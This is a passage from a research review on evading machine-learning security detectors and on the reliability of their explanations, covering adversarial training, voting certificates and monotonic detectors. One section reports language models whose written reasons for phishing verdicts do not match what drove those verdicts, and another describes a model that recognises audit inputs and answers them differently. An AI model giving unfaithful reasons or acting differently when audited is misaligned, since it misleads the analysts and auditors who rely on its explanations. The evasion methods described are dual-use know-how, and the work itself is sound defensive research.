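El-Mahmoud and colleagues also attacked the neural network with full knowledge of it, then repaired the altered records so that they obeyed the rules. With changes of up to 0.1 per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-step gradient attack called FGSM misled the network 63.7% of the time before repair and 51.5% after it. For PGD, which takes many smaller steps, success fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. Impossible records therefore accounted for some, but less than half, of the attacks' original success. An attacker who searched only among valid records might succeed more often, but the researchers didn't test this. A record can also obey every stated rule even though no real packets could produce it.

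The theorem holds whatever the experiments found, but the experiments don't show that rule-breaking inputs caused the differences, because the researchers did not measure how often the standard methods scored such inputs. They also don't report the exact rules, random seeds or data splits needed to reproduce the work. No analysts took part, and the data sets include CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, which have the faults described earlier.

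### Explanations that shift while verdicts hold

An explanation can also become less reliable under attack. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, proposed a Robustness Index to summarise how accuracy falls as an attack gets stronger:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^{ε_max} Acc(ε) dε

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any feature, and Acc(ε) is the detector's accuracy under an attack of that strength. The index is the average accuracy over all strengths up to ε_max. For a neural network that classified web addresses, accuracy under FGSM fell from about 0.91 to 0.30, and the index was 0.62. On a balanced data set, a detector that labelled every address as phishing would score 0.5 however strong the attack, so a middling index doesn't show that a detector is useful.

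The same researchers extended the idea to explanations in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They calculated SHAP attributions before and after an attack and averaged the absolute change over all features and test inputs. They called this the drift, *D*(ε), and defined an Explainability Stability Index:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫₀^{ε_max} [ *D*(ε) / *D*(ε_max) ] dε

If drift grows linearly with attack strength, the index is 0.5. If it jumps to its final level under the weakest attack, the index is close to zero. The index measures the shape of the curve, not the size of the drift, so a model whose attributions barely move can have the same score as one whose attributions change completely.

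They tested random forests and XGBoost against three black-box attacks, including ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to an input and measuring how the model's score changes. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The table shows their results for phishing addresses and for HIKARI-2021, a data set of encrypted network traffic.

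| Data set and detector | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | Explanation stability, ZOO | Explanation stability, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

On phishing addresses, XGBoost looked almost perfectly robust against ZOO (0.980) but very weak against Square Attack (0.362). XGBoost adds up the outputs of decision trees, so its own output stays constant over small regions and then jumps. When ZOO makes a tiny change to the input, it therefore usually estimates a gradient of zero, which gives it no direction to follow. Allowing ZOO more queries didn't help on this data set. The gap between the two attacks was similar on all four data sets and over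 five repetitions with different random seeds. A vendor who reported only the ZOO result would greatly overstate the detector's robustness.

The ZOO attack hardly changed XGBoost's verdicts on phishing addresses, but it changed the explanations for them. The low stability score means that much of this change appeared even under the weakest attacks. An analyst could therefore receive a correct verdict with a different list of reasons, and might investigate the wrong part of the alert.

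It is less clear that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile than a random forest's. Under ZOO, XGBoost had the lower stability score on all four data sets, but under Square Attack it had the higher score on HIKARI-2021. It scored higher there because its drift grew more gradually, even though its average drift was about ten times as large. The drift sizes aren't directly comparable, because the software measured XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. The attacks also did not preserve the relations between features, so some of the drift may come from records that no real traffic could produce.

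A faithful explanation should change when an attack changes how a detector reaches the same verdict, so drift isn't always a fault. Some detectors use unusual attributions to flag attacks. An auditor who finds drift needs to check whether the new explanation accurately reflects how the detector handled the new input before treating it as an error.

### Deliberately altered explanations

An attacker who can't get a file past a detector may still be able to mislead the analyst who reads the alert. Suppose a linear malware detector flags a file because of a suspicious import that adds 2.0 to the score. The attacker inserts a text string from a well-known but unrelated malware family, which adds 3.0. The detector still flags the file, but the string is now the top reason listed. The explanation is faithful to how the detector scored the file, but it leads the analyst to investigate the wrong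 threat.

A vendor controls the model, so it has other ways to alter explanations. As El-Mahmoud and colleagues note, earlier researchers showed that a model can recognise the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate and respond to them differently. Such a detector could rely on the sender's country for real emails but pass the copies to a harmless second model, so that the country never appears in an explanation. The two detectors in the SYN example differ in the same way, though nobody designed them to deceive.

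An explanation method that used only realistic inputs would make deliberate manipulation harder, because the model could not distinguish an audit from ordinary use. Requiring inputs to follow a short list of rules may not be enough, since an input can satisfy every rule and still look unlike real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their methods against deliberate manipulation.

### Explanations as a guide to evasion

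Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, used attributions to choose what to change in an evasion attack. Their detector was a transformer that read function names in the order a program might call them. With full access to the model, they used Integrated Gradients to find the names that pushed the score towards malicious, replaced them and tried again if the detector still raised an alert.

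The attack succeeded 88% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the number of rounds, against a detector trained on about 9,600 files, and 62% to 70% of the time against one trained on about 148,000 files. The researchers changed the list that the detector reads and did not rebuild working programs. They also do not report a comparison with replacing names at random, so it is unclear how much the attributions helped.

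An attacker with full access could use the gradients directly, so this experiment doesn't show how much an outsider would gain from a published explanation. The earlier four-feature malware detector is a better example. A file without feature C received a Shapley contribution of +0.6 from that feature. An outsider who saw this number would know, without submitting a test file, that adding C lowers the score.

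### Language models whose reasons don't match their verdicts

A language model that classifies an email can also write a reason for its verdict, but that reason is generated text and may not describe what led to the verdict. For example, the model might classify a message as phishing because of the sender's address and then write that the wording was too urgent.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) tests for this mismatch with CC-SHAP. This measure estimates how much each word of the email contributed to the verdict and to the written explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates. A score of 1 means that the same words influenced both in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that the two sets have little in common.

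The researchers used 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones.

| Model | CC-SHAP on phishing emails | Phishing emails recognised | Legitimate emails recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The model that caught the most phishing gave reasons with little connection to its verdicts. The two Llama models were highly consistent but missed most of the phishing emails, so their explanations would mostly have justified wrong verdicts. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's accuracy from the consistency of its explanations, or the reverse.

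Three small, old models and 40 emails are too little evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and consistency. CC-SHAP also shows only whether the same words mattered to the verdict and the written reason, not whether the reason is true. A model could draw on the sender's address for both and still make a false claim about it. CC-SHAP also masks words, which creates emails that nobody would send, so it may be domain-blind too.

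### Who should see the explanations

Attributions, like counterfactuals, can help an attacker, so a vendor has good reason to hide both from people who submit files anonymously.

Hiding explanations gives limited protection, however. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only scores, so anyone who can see a detector's scores can compute explanations without the vendor's help. This can take thousands of queries, which the operator can limit or notice. An attacker can also explain a substitute model, or buy the product and read the explanations it shows to customers. The attacker whose lab Sophos investigated was running two commercial security products there. A vendor that wants to keep explanations from attackers therefore has to restrict scores as well, and assume that anything it shows customers will become public.

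An auditor needs to run the detector, because the vendor's explanations may be unstable, ignore the rules of the file format or protocol, or be deliberately false, and the auditor can't otherwise tell which. With access to the model, the auditor can record every input that the explanation method scores and count how many break those rules. The auditor can also test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by replacing features only with values that keep the input valid. If the vendor fears leaks, the auditor can do this work in a supervised test environment.

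Other people can manage with less detailed explanations. Analysts mostly want to understand the threat and seldom need exact weights. The owner of a blocked web page could be told just that the page shows a bank's logo on an address that doesn't belong to the bank. That would help an attacker very little, since whoever built the page already knows whose logo is on it.

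## Training and certifying detectors against evasion

Adversarial training uses altered files that got past a detector to train its next version. This often makes known attacks much less successful, but it doesn't prove that a new attack will fail. A certificate does, but only for a stated set of changes.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's settings, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the correct labels. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the worst altered version of each example:

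min_θ Σ [ λ · max_{*x*′ ∈ *P*(*x*)} *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) + (1 − λ) · *L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training example with label *y*, *P*(*x*) is the set of permitted altered versions, and *L* is the loss. The weight λ, often 0.5, sets how much the attacked examples count. The inner maximum is the attacker's search and the outer minimum is the defender's response. The worst version of an example changes as the model learns, so the software has to repeat the search throughout training.

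In the earlier four-feature example, adding C and D lowered the malware's score from 3.5 to 1.7, below the threshold of 2.5. Training on the altered file moves the negative weights of C and D toward zero. If both rose to −0.4, the file would score 2.7 and trigger an alert. Any legitimate program with all four features would also trigger an alert, because it would get the same score.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied adversarial training to yes/no features of malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences, and found that, except for adversarial training, defences borrowed from image recognition mostly worked poorly on malware.

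### The cost of examples that still run

Attacked programs take longer to produce than attacked images because a program has to keep working after every change. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) wanted to train MalConv against three attacks. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes. The first attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. At that rate, producing the 220,000 attacked programs needed for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years.

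The researchers stopped each attack after a few rounds, removed slow code and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. The table shows the best results against a white-box attacker. An attack succeeded if it brought the score below the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training on the same attack |
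|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 5% |
| Appending bytes | 84% | 30% |
| Rewriting instructions | 26% | 6% |

Training on one round of gradient-guided code-moving gave most of the benefit of training on ten. One round cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, while ten rounds cut it to 9% but took more than three times as long per program. Training on random code-moving, without guidance from the gradient, cut it only to 78%.

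Rullo argues that adversarial training protects only against the pattern of changes used in training. Lucas and colleagues, however, found that training on one attack reduced the success of others by up to 65%, and that a model trained on all three attacks came close to the best result against each.

Stronger training examples can also make a detector much worse. Training with appended data of up to 5% of a file's size reduced detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Appending attacks then succeeded more often, because keeping false alarms down required a threshold so high that an attacker could easily get a malicious file's score below it.

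These results come from attacks on 100 malicious programs, all 32-bit Windows files that their makers had not compressed or encrypted. Much real malware is outside that group.

### Training on examples that could not exist

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training could use unrealistic adversarial examples in place of realistic ones, since the unrealistic ones are much faster to generate. For Windows malware, a generic gradient attack on the features took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered the actual file took 45 seconds.

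For botnet traffic, training on unrealistic attack examples worked as well as training on realistic ones. The researchers trained detectors on records from a generic attack, none of which obeyed the known constraints on the features. They then tested the detectors with FENCE, an attack that keeps related features consistent. The table shows how many of the botnet flows altered by FENCE each detector still recognised.

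| Botnet | Ordinary training | Trained on impossible records | Trained on FENCE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |

A detector that flagged every flow would also score 100% on this test. The Rbot detector was poor even without an attack. Given one botnet flow and one normal flow, it gave the botnet flow the higher score only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Neris result is more convincing, because that detector ranked such pairs correctly about 97% of the time after training on impossible records. However, FENCE changes features rather than packets, so none of these results comes from replayed traffic.

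For malware, training on impossible examples gave little or no protection, however many the researchers used. They attribute the difference from the botnet result to the direction and distance that each attack moves an example. In the botnet test, the generic attack and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, so a detector that learned to resist one also resisted the other. In the malware test, the realistic attack moved examples in a different direction from the generic attack, and much further.

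On a set of offensive tweets, an attack that replaced words with synonyms cut a classifier's accuracy to 12%. Training on misspelled tweets helped only partly, raising accuracy under the attack to 19%, compared with 43% after training on tweets with synonyms. Using four times as many misspelled tweets didn't close the gap. This adds to the earlier doubts about training phishing detectors on garbled emails.

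Raw-byte malware detectors may benefit more from impossible examples. Lucas and colleagues also tried "Greedy" training, which overwrites the most influential bytes with evasive values even if the program would no longer run. It gave some protection against all three of their attacks. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a later paper by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, describes Greedy training as faster and promising but far less effective. Attacking a detector with working files is the only reliable way to judge it if it was hardened with little computation.

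### Using a learned attacker to harden detectors

The attack used in training also determines how well the protection carries over to other attacks. *REPLICANT* describes an attacker that learns a general strategy for altering Android malware. The attacker picks pieces of code from benign apps to add to a malicious one, and decides when to submit the result to the detector. It learns by trial and error on a substitute model and sees only the verdicts of the detector it is targeting.

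The researchers tested REPLICANT on 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, which differed in model, features or training period, using only malware that the detectors had originally caught. On average, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the detector within 20 queries, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack. Adding code at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so having useful pieces of code available accounted for much of the success.

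To harden a detector, the researchers trained a new attacker with full access to it, added every evasive app the attacker found to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. They repeated this 15 times for each of seven detectors. For comparison, they did the same with APG, an attack based on Pierazzi and colleagues' method of transplanting code. APG always picks the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most. Both attackers then tried to evade the hardened detectors.

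| Attack used to harden the detectors | REPLICANT's success | APG's success |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples gave better protection on average, even against APG. The researchers attribute this to variety, since APG tends to choose the same few pieces of code while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. Results differed widely between detectors, though, and APG still evaded one of the REPLICANT-hardened detectors 51% of the time.

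Hardening also made the detectors worse at ordinary detection at first. In the first month of testing, the hardened detectors had an average F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the originals, and one detector's score dropped from 0.79 to 0.61. Over three years, the hardened detectors averaged slightly higher than the originals, at 0.30 compared with 0.27, but both scores are poor because malware and ordinary apps had changed too much for detectors that were never updated.

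The protection also depended on the attacker having no new code to use. In another test, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with all the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. Code from benign apps is easy to find, so this seriously limits how far the 9.9% figure applies to a deployed detector.

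Monthly updates help detectors cope with changes in malware, but ordinary updates gradually undo the hardening. When the researchers included newly attacked examples in each update, the F1 score was almost the same as with ordinary updates (0.49 versus 0.50), and the attackers' average success rate was only 0.6%. But these attackers used a fixed strategy from the start of the period, so the test doesn't show how well a newly trained attacker would do.

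### Adding penalties to an intrusion detector

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage an unwanted property. Nasir and colleagues combined it with adversarial training for a small network that classifies traffic flows. When an attack changes the input, each layer's output shifts in turn, so they measured the size of each shift relative to the layer's normal output. They added these relative shifts to the loss, giving each layer its own weight, which the software adjusted during training. The table gives accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 data.

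| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial with layer penalties | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

The penalties helped by about four points, but white-box attacks still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The attacks changed features without producing real traffic.

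The penalties probably didn't produce the improvement in the way the researchers suggest. Their method requires positive weights, but training drove both to about −19, and a negative weight rewards large shifts instead of discouraging them. The measured shifts still got smaller, so some other part of the training must have outweighed this effect.

The PGD test was also weak. Each feature could change by up to 0.3, but the software took only ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so it could move at most 0.1 from there. FGSM used the full 0.3 in one step. This may be why PGD, normally the stronger attack, did less damage to the hardened networks than FGSM.

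### Certificates from voting

In smoothing, a detector classifies many partial copies of a file and takes a majority vote. A change that can affect only a few of the votes provably can't reverse a large enough majority.

In window voting, the detector divides the file into fixed windows and classifies each one separately. DRSM and the chunk-based smoothing of Gibert and colleagues use versions of it. Suppose a detector classifies 15 of a file's 20 windows as malicious and 5 as benign. An attacker who overwrites a continuous stretch no longer than one window can change at most two windows, because the stretch can cross only one boundary. Even if both windows are then classified as benign, the malicious windows still outnumber the benign ones 13 to 7, so the verdict doesn't change.

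In general, with *m* malicious votes and *b* benign ones, the verdict is safe as long as the attacker touches fewer than (*m* − *b*)/2 windows, which here means at most four. An altered stretch three windows long, or 300 KB in a 2 MB file, touches at most four windows and leaves a vote of 11 to 9 at worst. The certificate therefore covers that change, but it doesn't cover five altered bytes in five different windows, which could produce a tie at 10 to 10.

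It also assumes that every other byte stays in place. Inserting one byte at the start of the file shifts the rest by one place, which changes the contents of every window. Appending data creates new windows. If an attacker added 11 windows of harmless content and all of them voted benign, the detector would classify the malware as benign by 16 votes to 15.

Voting can also miss malware that occupies only a small part of a file. If an attacker hides malicious code in one window of a legitimate program, the other 19 windows may outvote it. MalConv's max-pooling is better suited to this case because a single suspicious stretch can determine the verdict.

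RS-Del handles insertions by classifying randomly shortened copies. It deletes each byte with probability *p*, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. Suppose a share *q* of all possible copies would be classed as malicious, and the attacker replaces *r* bytes. The random deletion removes all the replaced bytes with probability *p^r*, and the remaining copy is then just like one from the original file. The malicious share can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p^r*, and the verdict is safe if

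*q* − (1 − *p^r*) > 0.5

The same limit holds for inserted bytes. It also holds for bytes the attacker deletes, because the random deletion might have removed them from the original anyway.

With *q* = 0.98 and *p* = 0.995, the verdict is safe against any 130 edits. But each copy of a 1 MB file then keeps only about 5,000 bytes, and the network has to recognise malware from those. With *p* = 0.9, each copy would keep a tenth of the file, but the certificate would cover only six edits. The software can test only a sample of copies, so it estimates *q*, and the certificate holds only at a stated level of confidence.

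A certificate shows that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct, so malware that the detector wrongly passes can also have one. A useful measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of files that the detector classifies correctly and certifies up to a given number of edits.

Smoothing also increases the computation needed for each verdict. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, put it at 4 to 22 times that of an undefended detector. They give 8 to 12 times for adversarial training and count that as daily computation too, but the increase comes from the longer training. Nasir and colleagues found that their hardened networks took the same 0.8 milliseconds per verdict as the ordinary one.

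### Is a size limit worth having?

An attacker can make more than 130 edits. Even the smallest limit in the experiments by Lucas and colleagues, 1% of the file's size, would allow about 5,000 added bytes in a 500 KB program. Rullo points out that malware can also change much more deeply. Ransomware that used to encrypt files itself might start doing so from inside another program, and the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of that change.

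Proponents of certificates can reply that a proven limit still makes evasion harder. It rules out every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented, whereas tests of an adversarially trained detector give evidence only about the attacks tried. Larger changes may also take an attacker more time or leave more for another scanner to notice.

The value of forcing an attacker to make extra changes depends on how hard those changes are. Appending 10,000 bytes is hardly more difficult than appending 100, so a certificate that covers 130 edits does little to stop that attack. Rewriting working code is harder. Lucas and colleagues found that attacks on their model usually succeeded within a few rounds early in training, but later used all the rounds allowed. Some guarantees hold for changes of any size, such as a monotonic detector's guarantee against added features.

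### Attacks designed against a defence

A defence can do well against existing attacks by blocking the way they search for evasive files, even though such files are still easy to make. Lucas and colleagues describe a defence that blanks out the parts of a file that don't contain executable code, which removes most appended bytes. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, can disguise the added bytes so that the detector can't tell whether they are code. Another defence hides a random quarter of the code from the detector. It lowered the success rate of code-moving attacks from 86% to 65%, but it also lowered detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 56% at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

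Other defences disrupt the gradients that attackers use. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's own method rounds features more coarsely when the detector is uncertain, and gives more weight to a second model. Its average attack success rate was 34.4%, higher than the 28.6% for adversarial training. It did best against an attack that uses gradients to find small changes, and they think the rounding probably disrupted those gradients. That is a reason for caution, because an attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They say their method also withstood adaptive attacks of this sort, but all their attacks altered feature values rather than working programs.

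If a defence chooses randomly among copies of a detector, an attacker can test a change on many copies and keep it if it helps evasion on average. If a secret key controls the defence, as in Gmail, the attacker can train substitute detectors with other keys.

Adversarial training can make a detector look much more robust than it is when tested only against the attack used in training. In the REPLICANT study, APG evaded a random forest trained on APG's examples only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 77.4% of the time.

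### Checking a claim of robustness

An auditor should ask the maker for the following:

- **The attack set.** The list should show which attacks the maker used in training, and include at least one that it didn't. A tester with full knowledge of the defence should have designed another. Random changes belong in the test too, since they show how much skill evasion requires.
- **The budget.** The maker should state what the attacker could change, how much, and with how many queries. It should also test larger budgets. If the attacker may change everything, almost any malware should be able to pass as a harmless file, so an attack that still fails is probably faulty.
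- **Working examples.** The results should say how many altered files ran, how many flows the testers replayed as packets, or how many people an altered page still deceived.
- **Clean accuracy.** The maker should compare the detector before and after hardening on the same unaltered data, including recent data, and give detection rates separately from overall accuracy.
- **The false-positive rate.** The attack test should use the threshold that the customer will use. If hardening changed the scores, the maker must set the threshold again before measuring either detection or evasion.
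- **The terms of any certificate.** These include the kinds of edit it covers, the certified accuracy at each number of edits, and the number of copies behind each vote.

Many makers won't have these results, because in many firms nobody is responsible for testing models against attack. The auditor then has to run the tests or report the claim as untested. Results also go out of date, and the REPLICANT experiments suggest repeating the tests whenever the maker updates the detector or attackers gain a new way to alter files.

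## Detectors designed to be both robust and explainable

Adversarial training can make a detector harder to evade, but it doesn't make its verdicts easier to understand. Some researchers have therefore looked for restrictions on a model that both limit the attacker and help the auditor. Most have tested one benefit far more thoroughly than the other.

### Monotonic detectors

A monotonic detector's score can't fall when the value of a feature rises. Íncer Romeo and colleagues proposed such detectors for malware in 2018. According to Gimenez and colleagues, these detectors resisted some attacks but were significantly worse at detecting malware.

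The earlier four-feature example shows both effects. The attacker evaded that detector by adding features with negative weights. If training forbids negative weights, the malicious file scores at least 3.5, above the threshold of 2.5, whatever the attacker adds. But a legitimate program with all four features now also scores at least 3.5 and triggers an alert, because the detector can no longer count signs of legitimate software in a file's favour.

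Gimenez and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for robustness. The attacker's permitted changes must never lower any feature, and the model must be monotonic. Suppose a malicious file *z* triggers an alert and the attacker changes it to *T*(*z*). The first condition gives φ(*T*(*z*)) ≥ φ(*z*) for every feature, and the second then gives

*f*(φ(*T*(*z*))) ≥ *f*(φ(*z*)) ≥ τ

so the altered file triggers an alert as well. Unlike a certificate from voting, this proof sets no limit on the number of changes.

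Few existing features meet the first condition. For example, an attacker can lower the proportion of any byte in a file by adding other bytes. The researchers therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. However, compressing or encrypting a program can hide part of its contents from static analysis, and so might lower a count that the proof assumes can only rise.

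They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a conversion of its features followed by a monotonic detector. This result has limited use because the converted feature can be the original detector's score, in which case the rewritten detector is monotonic but no easier to build or read.

### Learning which features an attacker can lower

Gimenez and colleagues used the converse to design ERDALT, which learns the conversion and the monotonic detector together. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to the near-equivalent CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by one and raises the other by one, so a detector that uses their sum gets the same input.

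ERDALT uses examples of attacks to find combinations of features that those attacks can't lower. It subtracts each original file's features from those of its attacked version, then trains a linear first layer so that none of these differences lowers any of the layer's outputs. Making several of these changes adds their differences together, so it can't lower those outputs either. Because the layers above are monotonic, the changes can't lower the detector's final score.

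This guarantee holds only if training covered every change the attacker can make and each change alters the features by the same amount in every file. Features that are proportions violate the second condition, because adding a string changes them more in a small file than in a large one.

The table compares some of the detectors. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malicious files that the detector still caught whichever of eight attacks was used.

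| Features | Model | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, without features that attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

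With the hand-picked features, the ordinary network already withstood every attack. Making it monotonic lowered its AUC by 21 points and allowed a proof of robustness, but didn't improve its measured robustness. On EMBER, the monotonic network had a lower AUC and was less robust than the ordinary one, because EMBER's features don't meet the proof's first condition.

ERDALT improved on the ordinary network in both respects, but a simpler defence did even better. The researchers trained an ordinary random forest only on features whose values had not fallen in any of their 1,033 attacked examples. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training also stopped every attack, but lowered the AUC to 85.5%.

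All eight attacks already existed, and each had only a minute per file. Even a perfect result on 200 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how much malware these detectors would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Whether monotonic detectors are easier to read

Gimenez and colleagues claim in one sentence that ERDALT's structure makes it more explainable than adversarial training. They didn't test this, but some advantages follow from the mathematics.

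An auditor can check with a single query whether a short list of features is enough to make a monotonic detector raise an alert. The auditor sets all the other features to their lowest possible values and scores the result. If the score still reaches the threshold, any file whose listed features have at least those values will trigger an alert, whatever its other features are. In the four-feature example, A and B alone score 3.5, so the auditor can ignore C and D. With an ordinary detector, the auditor would have to consider combinations of the remaining features, because some of them might lower the score.

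Attributions also become less confusing. In the earlier Shapley example, a file received a contribution of +0.6 from a feature it didn't contain. This can't happen in a linear detector without negative weights, where a missing feature contributes zero or less. An attacker who sees the attributions learns less, because they identify only features to remove, and removing them may break the malware.

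Some monotonic detectors are still hard to read despite these advantages. A list of features sufficient to trigger an alert may contain hundreds of them, and a detector made of several hundred trees is hard to follow even if every tree is monotonic. ERDALT's combined features are easy to understand when they add two related counts, but not when they mix dozens of unrelated ones. Its training favors combined features that stay close to one original feature, but nobody has tested whether analysts can follow the result.

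### Spreading the weight over many features

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, limited the weight of every feature in the linear Android detector DREBIN, so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The result was Sec-SVM, which Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. Training minimises

½ Σ *wₖ*² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ f*(*xᵢ*)), with *wₖ* between a lower and an upper limit

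Here *wₖ* is the weight of feature *k*, and *yᵢ* is +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a benign one. The first sum keeps the weights small, the second penalises apps that the detector gets wrong or barely gets right, and *C* balances the two.

The limits on the weights provide a modest guarantee. Suppose a malicious app scores 3 points above the threshold and no weight is below −0.2. An attacker who can only add features must then add more than 15 to evade detection. With a lower limit of −1, four might be enough.

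Demontis and colleagues report that their method resisted evasion better than earlier methods and only slightly lowered detection of unaltered malware. They didn't try to stop attacks that defeat static analysis altogether, such as encrypting the whole program, because such attacks tend to leave traces that call for dynamic analysis instead.

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Sec-SVM showed that the number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because a single piece of code copied from a benign app can add many features at once.

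In a linear detector, the weights are also the explanation. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether evenly spread attributions indicate a robust detector in general. They compared five linear and nonlinear learning methods on two sets of Android apps. For each detector, they measured how evenly the attributions were spread and how well it kept detecting malware as an attacker added more features.

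Evenness correlated strongly with robustness when measured on explanations from Integrated Gradients or from a simpler method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. The gradient alone was not a reliable guide, because for a linear detector it is the same for every app.

An auditor could use evenness as a quick early check before commissioning an attack. It can't replace the attack, because its correlation with robustness across five methods may not hold for a sixth. That correlation might also weaken if a maker trained a detector to score well on evenness.

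Sec-SVM tries to keep a few features from dominating the score, which makes a short list of the top features less useful to an analyst. If all 48 features of an average app in the DREBIN data counted equally, the top five would account for only about a tenth of the score. Each weight is still exact and easy to look up, so the design suits an auditor who can examine the whole list better than an analyst who has time for only five items.

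### Comparing inputs with learned prototypes

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a network that computes its explanation along with its verdict. XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, such as phishing or legitimate. Each prototype is a list of numbers that represents a typical pattern.

Each prototype has a mask that selects some of the input's features and sets the rest to zero. A neural network called the encoder converts the selected features into a list of numbers, and XSEC measures its distance *d* from the prototype. The similarity score is

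*s* = log[ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, the score is 4.6 for an exact match, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3. The last layer computes the verdict from these similarity scores alone.

XSEC explains a verdict by taking the most similar prototypes of the predicted class and adding up their masks, weighted by similarity. For example, if a page matches one prototype with a score of 3 based on its links and images, and another with a score of 1 based on its links and a form, then links receive an importance of 4, images 3 and the form 1.

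The masks are the same for every input after training. If every mask has a zero for the sender's country, the country provably can't affect any verdict, and an auditor can confirm this by reading the masks instead of sending thousands of queries. Training pushes mask values toward exactly zero or one but doesn't guarantee them, so the auditor has to check.

A mask gives the same weight to all the features it selects, even those the encoder hardly uses. The explanation shows which features the encoder could use, but not how it combined them or whether a high value was suspicious. It also leaves out prototypes of other classes, which can still influence the verdict.

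XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.33% over five tasks. The table compares it with an ordinary convolutional network. For the last two tasks, the false-positive rates are averages over the classes.

| Task | XSEC accuracy | Ordinary network | XSEC false-positive rate | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF files | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.45% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
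| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.45% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 96.53% | 1.32% | 0.89% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

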